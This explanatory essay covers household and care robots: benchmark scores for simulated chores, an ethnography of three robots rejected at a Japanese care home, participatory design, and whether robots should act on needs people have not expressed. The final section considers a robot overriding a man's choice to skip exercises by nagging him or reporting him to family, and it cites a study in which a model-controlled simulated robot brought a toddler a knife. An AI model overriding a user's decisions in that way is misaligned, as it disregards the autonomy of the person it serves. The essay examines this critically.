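Robots have improved quickly on these tasks. In 2024, a controller trained to turn camera images directly into movements failed all three activities that Li and colleagues tested it on. The first competition, in 2025, had 50 tasks, and the second, in 2026, had 100, all in simulated houses.

*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) describes the competition's two measures. A run is a full success if every goal condition is true at the end. The Q-score gives partial credit. It is 1 for a full success and otherwise the share of conditions that are true. Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge* gives the first competition's results, and three reports from 2026 show how results have changed since then: *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, by He, Ye and colleagues, who came second; *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, by Larchenko,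 Zarin and colleagues, who came ninth; and *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, by the developers of a system called A²-MEAS.

| System | Tasks | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective, winner in 2025 | 50, private test | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| He and colleagues, second in 2026 | 100, private test | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Larchenko and colleagues, ninth in 2026 | 100, public test | 0.446 | 27.3% |
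| A²-MEAS, 2026 | The 50 tasks from 2025, public test | 0.619 | 41.4% |

Easier tasks don't explain the improvement. Larchenko and colleagues had also won in 2025. Their trained network's score on the same 50 tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371, even though the time limit had fallen from 2 to 1.5 times as long as a person took.

The same Q-score can mean different things to a householder. A²-MEAS averaged 0.700 both for scrubbing a bathroom floor and for tidying a bathroom. It finished the scrubbing in seven of ten runs, so the other three must have scored zero. It finished the tidying in two runs, and the other eight averaged (7 − 2) / 8 ≈ 0.63. A bathroom that is 63% tidy still leaves the householder less to do. Partial completion is less useful in cooking, because meeting half of the conditions for a meal doesn't feed anyone.

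Robots in the competition also don't have to do much of the work of understanding people. Larchenko and colleagues' network receives a learned code for each of the 100 tasks instead of an instruction, so nobody could ask it for a slightly different task. On 14 tasks that the network did badly, the team used the general AI model GPT-6 Astra instead, which raised the average Q-score from 0.108 to 0.639. Astra had practised each task beforehand with access to the formal goal and feedback on which conditions were true. A household can't supply either unless someone writes down its wishes in the same form. Astra's runs also took about 17 times as long as the activity itself and cost tens of dollars each.

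Other problems don't show up in simulation. In the 2024 study, a robot succeeded at collecting rubbish in about 40% of simulated runs. In the mock-up apartment that the researchers had scanned to make the simulation, a real robot succeeded in 22% of 27 runs when people chose its actions and in none of 26 when the trained controller did. Those controllers are now well out of date, but the 2026 scores come with no comparable real-world figures.

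### Three robots in a Japanese care home

Care is harder to specify than housework because part of what people need is contact with their caregiver. The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home he calls Sakura. It had 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89. Almost all the residents had some dementia or a serious physical disability, and more than half used wheelchairs. Wright watched the staff work before any robots arrived, then followed trials of three robots.

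Wright had also spent three months with the engineers who ran the Robot Care Project, a government programme and the largest of its kind. They worked from statistics about everyday activities such as bathing and moving around. According to Allison's review of his book, *Robots Won't Save Japan*, they didn't ask care workers for their views.

| Robot | Purpose | What staff and residents wanted | What happened |
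|---|---|---|---|
| Hug, a lifting machine | Move residents and protect carers' backs | Carers wanted to lift people with their own hands | Staff rejected it |
| Paro, a soft robotic seal | Comfort residents by responding to touch and sound | Some residents enjoyed it, but staff wanted to give personal attention themselves | The home didn't keep it |
| Pepper, a humanoid | Lead exercises and entertain residents | The manager hoped for the national anthem and local songs | The trial model didn't allow a choice of songs, and the home didn't keep it |

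Hug's failure is the most surprising. Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won’t Save Japan*, notes that staff lift some residents eight times a day. Wright told Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that more than 80% of the care workers reported back pain, though Allison's review gives 58%. Either way, the engineers had identified a serious problem. Yet staff objected to Hug perhaps more than to any other robot, and one said it moved residents "like a piece of luggage".

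Hug could satisfy the postcondition of a lift, which is that the resident is safely in the chair. But carers and residents at Sakura also touched and joked during lifts, which gave both of them peace of mind. For the carers, Hug therefore removed one of the occasions on which they looked after someone. A machine that takes over the heaviest step is plainly helpful if care is seen as a series of separate physical and verbal steps, a view Wright calls "algorithmic care".

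The robots also made work for staff, who had to clean, store, update and move them. Marshall concludes that residents got little from the robots unless a member of staff joined in, so even a robot for entertaining people took up a carer's time. After the trials, the manager decided that none of the three had saved enough labour.

The staff weren't hostile to technology in general. They kept their records on iPads, and the home later bought robotic vacuum cleaners because nobody wanted to vacuum and mop. This fits the American survey fairly well, in which people wanted machines for floors and not for recreation. Lifting is the exception. It looks like the kind of tedious work people are happy to hand over, and if a survey had listed it as "lifting heavy loads", respondents would probably have ranked it high.

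### How far the care-home evidence goes

One home's experience with three robots can't settle whether care robots are useful, but other Japanese homes seem to have had similar trouble. Allison cites a 2019 study of more than 9,000 care facilities in which only about 10% had introduced any care robot. Marshall adds that fewer than half of the care staff in those places found them useful. Wright found substantial evidence that homes that had bought robots largely stopped using them within a few months. The trials at Sakura lasted six weeks, so people might later have stopped using even a robot they liked at the end of a trial.

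Results from other countries are more favourable. According to *Shawn Bender on his book, Feeling Machines* (CaMP Anthropology, 2025), Denmark was the first country to integrate Paro into dementia care, and German doctors were the first to use HAL, a Japanese robotic exoskeleton, to help people walk again. This adoption suggests that a robot's usefulness depends partly on the institution, its routines and who is there to operate it, though it doesn't prove that patients benefited.

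In more recent fieldwork, De Togni found that some Japanese carers, both professionals and relatives, welcome help with heavy physical work such as lifting, while others worry that care will become impersonal (Asia Times, 2026). She expects lifting, mobility and routine monitoring to become the most accepted uses. The technology isn't ready for much more. In one Tokyo laboratory, engineers had practised lifting a mannequin from a bed hundreds of times over several weeks, with mixed results. Some of the robots she saw elsewhere worked only on cleared floors, with engineers standing by or controlling them from a distance.

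### Designing with users

Wright recommends involving users at every stage, from the first design to disposal. Participatory design tries to do this by giving future users a say in what the robot is for and what counts as success.

For example, engineers designing a robot to feed people who can't use their arms might, without consulting users, count each bite as a success when the food reaches the person's mouth. A user might point out that she likes to talk during meals, and that a fork held in front of her face would stop her. She might prefer a robot that waits until she looks at the plate, even if dinner takes twice as long. The engineers could then change the success test before building anything, whereas a long trial might show them only that she had stopped using the robot.

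To take part, users have to know roughly what robots can do, and engineers have to describe it without technical terms. *Robotic capabilities framework* (Ianniello, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2025) offers a shared vocabulary for this. It describes what a robot may be able to do in a particular task and setting, but not how the machine works inside. Workers and engineers can use it to go through a job together and decide which parts a person should keep. Sociologists call something like this a "boundary object", which different groups can use in their own ways while still talking about the same thing.

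The framework grew out of a project with an aviation organisation that wanted robots to take over some of the heavy work in its workshops. The project's engineers and designers disagreed even about what a robot was. Over about four months, they held two focus groups and many individual discussions, then compared the results with earlier research and revised the wording.

At Sakura, such a vocabulary might have let carers specify which parts of lifting a resident a machine could do. They could have said that a machine could bear the resident's weight as long as a carer kept their hands on the resident and the carer and resident could talk. Hug might still have failed to meet those conditions, but the engineers would have known that before they built it.

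This use of the framework remains a hope. Ianniello and colleagues tested it by asking roboticists to describe robots already on the market and by running a design session with students. Neither test involved the workers the framework is meant to help. A shared vocabulary also gives workers no power over the decision. If an employer has already bought a robot, carers may have to use it even after explaining clearly what is wrong with it.

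The people whose needs matter most may find it hardest to participate. Many of Sakura's residents couldn't have spent an afternoon discussing what robots can do. Designers can invite relatives or carers to speak for them, but may then hear about the relatives' and carers' own needs instead.

### What people want and what they can get

Robotic vacuum cleaners are the only household robots that are already common, and they partly meet a want near the top of the survey. They can clean an open floor, but they can't scrub behind a toilet or lift a wet towel out of the way, which are the tasks that make cleaning a bathroom unpleasant.

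General-purpose robots are starting to reach homes. The Wuhan humanoids that load dishwashers are in home trials, and the San Francisco company sells cleaning by humanoid robots. Research robots can do more. The one Huh and colleagues tested tidied a kitchen it had never seen, but it is not a product. Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) treats laundry as the real test of such machines, and laundry is closer to what people ask for than athletic demonstrations are.

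The benchmark gives a rough idea of which chores might come next. These are results for A²-MEAS, with ten simulated runs of each task:

| Task | Q-score | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cook a brisket | 0.733 | 7 |
| Scrub a bathroom floor | 0.700 | 7 |
| Box up food after dinner | 0.700 | 5 |
| Tidy a bathroom | 0.700 | 2 |
| Cook Brussels sprouts | 0.112 | 0 |
| Clean a patio | 0.000 | 0 |

Tasks that are hard for a robot aren't necessarily hard for a person. Sprouts are harder than brisket for the robot, but most cooks would find them easier. The tasks that are easiest for a robot also aren't necessarily the ones people want done, so a company that sells whichever skills work first may offer brisket to customers who would rather have a clean patio.

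Buyers also need to know what happens in the failed runs. A robot that scrubs the floor properly in 70% of runs and does nothing in the rest might be worth having. Hardly anyone would want a robot with the same success rate that flooded the bathroom each time it failed.

### Wants against needs

People's answers about robots aren't always a good guide to what would help them. Survey respondents rated short descriptions of chores without seeing a robot do any of them or learning what one would cost. The carers at Sakura had tried Hug, so their opinions were better informed, but they still turned it down even though it might have protected their health.

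An engineer could argue that the carers were mistaken. Back injuries build up slowly, and people often underestimate such risks. Staff might also have got used to Hug in time, as people do with other safety equipment. On this view, designers should build what people need and expect them to want it later.

The carers could reply that they had more than one need. Their work was low-paid and had little prestige, and Allison reports that one of the main reasons they liked it was that it was slow and personal. A machine that saved their backs but made the job feel like warehouse work might make some of them leave, which would worsen the shortage it was supposed to relieve. This reply seems stronger, because the engineers' case depends on having counted all the needs, and they hadn't asked the carers. The back pain would still need to be reduced, perhaps with a lifting aid that keeps the carer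 close to the resident, or by hiring more staff so that each person lifts less often.

We can't tell from Wright's evidence how residents would have fared if staff had kept using Hug. A home could find out by offering the machine for several months, letting each carer and resident choose or refuse it for each lift, and recording injuries as well as opinions.

### Residents, carers and buyers

A robot's user and the person who operates it may want different things. At Sakura, some residents welcomed Paro, while staff objected that the robots interfered with the personal touch. Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, argues that Paro may have served the residents better than the staff or Wright thought. He points out that many people in care are disabled and that research on care robots often overlooks their perspective.

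Carers have good reason to speak for residents. They know the residents well and may notice distress that a visitor would miss. But they also have interests of their own. A carer who finds Paro a nuisance to clean, or who thinks it undignified for an old woman to stroke a toy, may underestimate how much a resident enjoys it. Wright mentions earlier research in which carers had to watch residents more closely because of how the residents reacted to Paro, which is a real burden, but one that falls on the staff.

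The disagreement matters less if each person can decide for themselves. A resident who likes Paro could keep it in her room, and one who dislikes being lifted by a machine could refuse it. But the buyer decides which robots they can choose from. A care home manager has to justify the expense, usually by saving labour, and can't do that with a robot that makes six residents happier but gives the staff more work. In a private home, the buyer may be a daughter who is mainly worried about her father's pills.

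Designers could at least report the results separately for each group. A single satisfaction score for "users" can hide that residents were pleased and carers weren't. Reporting residents' comfort, carers' workload and the buyer's costs side by side would show who was giving something up, though it wouldn't settle which matters most.

### Needs nobody has expressed

De Togni describes how good carers, without being asked, notice a change in a patient's mood, adjust the way they speak and offer comfort. A robot that waited for instructions would do none of this. It would be least useful to people with dementia, who may not be able to say that they are thirsty or in pain.

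One objection is that the robot may be wrong about the situation. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, once as written questions and once as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always responded well in writing. When they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and the smaller model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary homes. Still, a model that can explain what a child needs may not recognise that a child is in front of it.

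The other objection is that people are entitled to neglect their own needs, and better perception wouldn't answer it. A man who skips his exercises may know what his doctor advised. If his robot keeps reminding him, or tells his family, it treats his decision as an oversight. The robot would also have to watch him constantly to detect that he had skipped his exercises.

Both objections are weaker when the robot only offers help. Asking "Would you like some water?" does little harm if the person isn't thirsty, and it leaves the decision to them. Acting without an answer seems justified mainly when the person can't give one and waiting could be dangerous, for example after a fall. Even then, the robot could call for help instead of lifting someone whose injuries it can't assess.

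Users could also settle some of this in advance. A woman in the early stages of dementia might tell her robot to remind her to drink, to call her son if she falls, and never to report what she eats. The purpose she gave the robot would then include her later needs. But two years later, she might push the glass away every time the robot brings it. The robot's designers would have to decide whether it should follow her earlier instruction or her present refusal.
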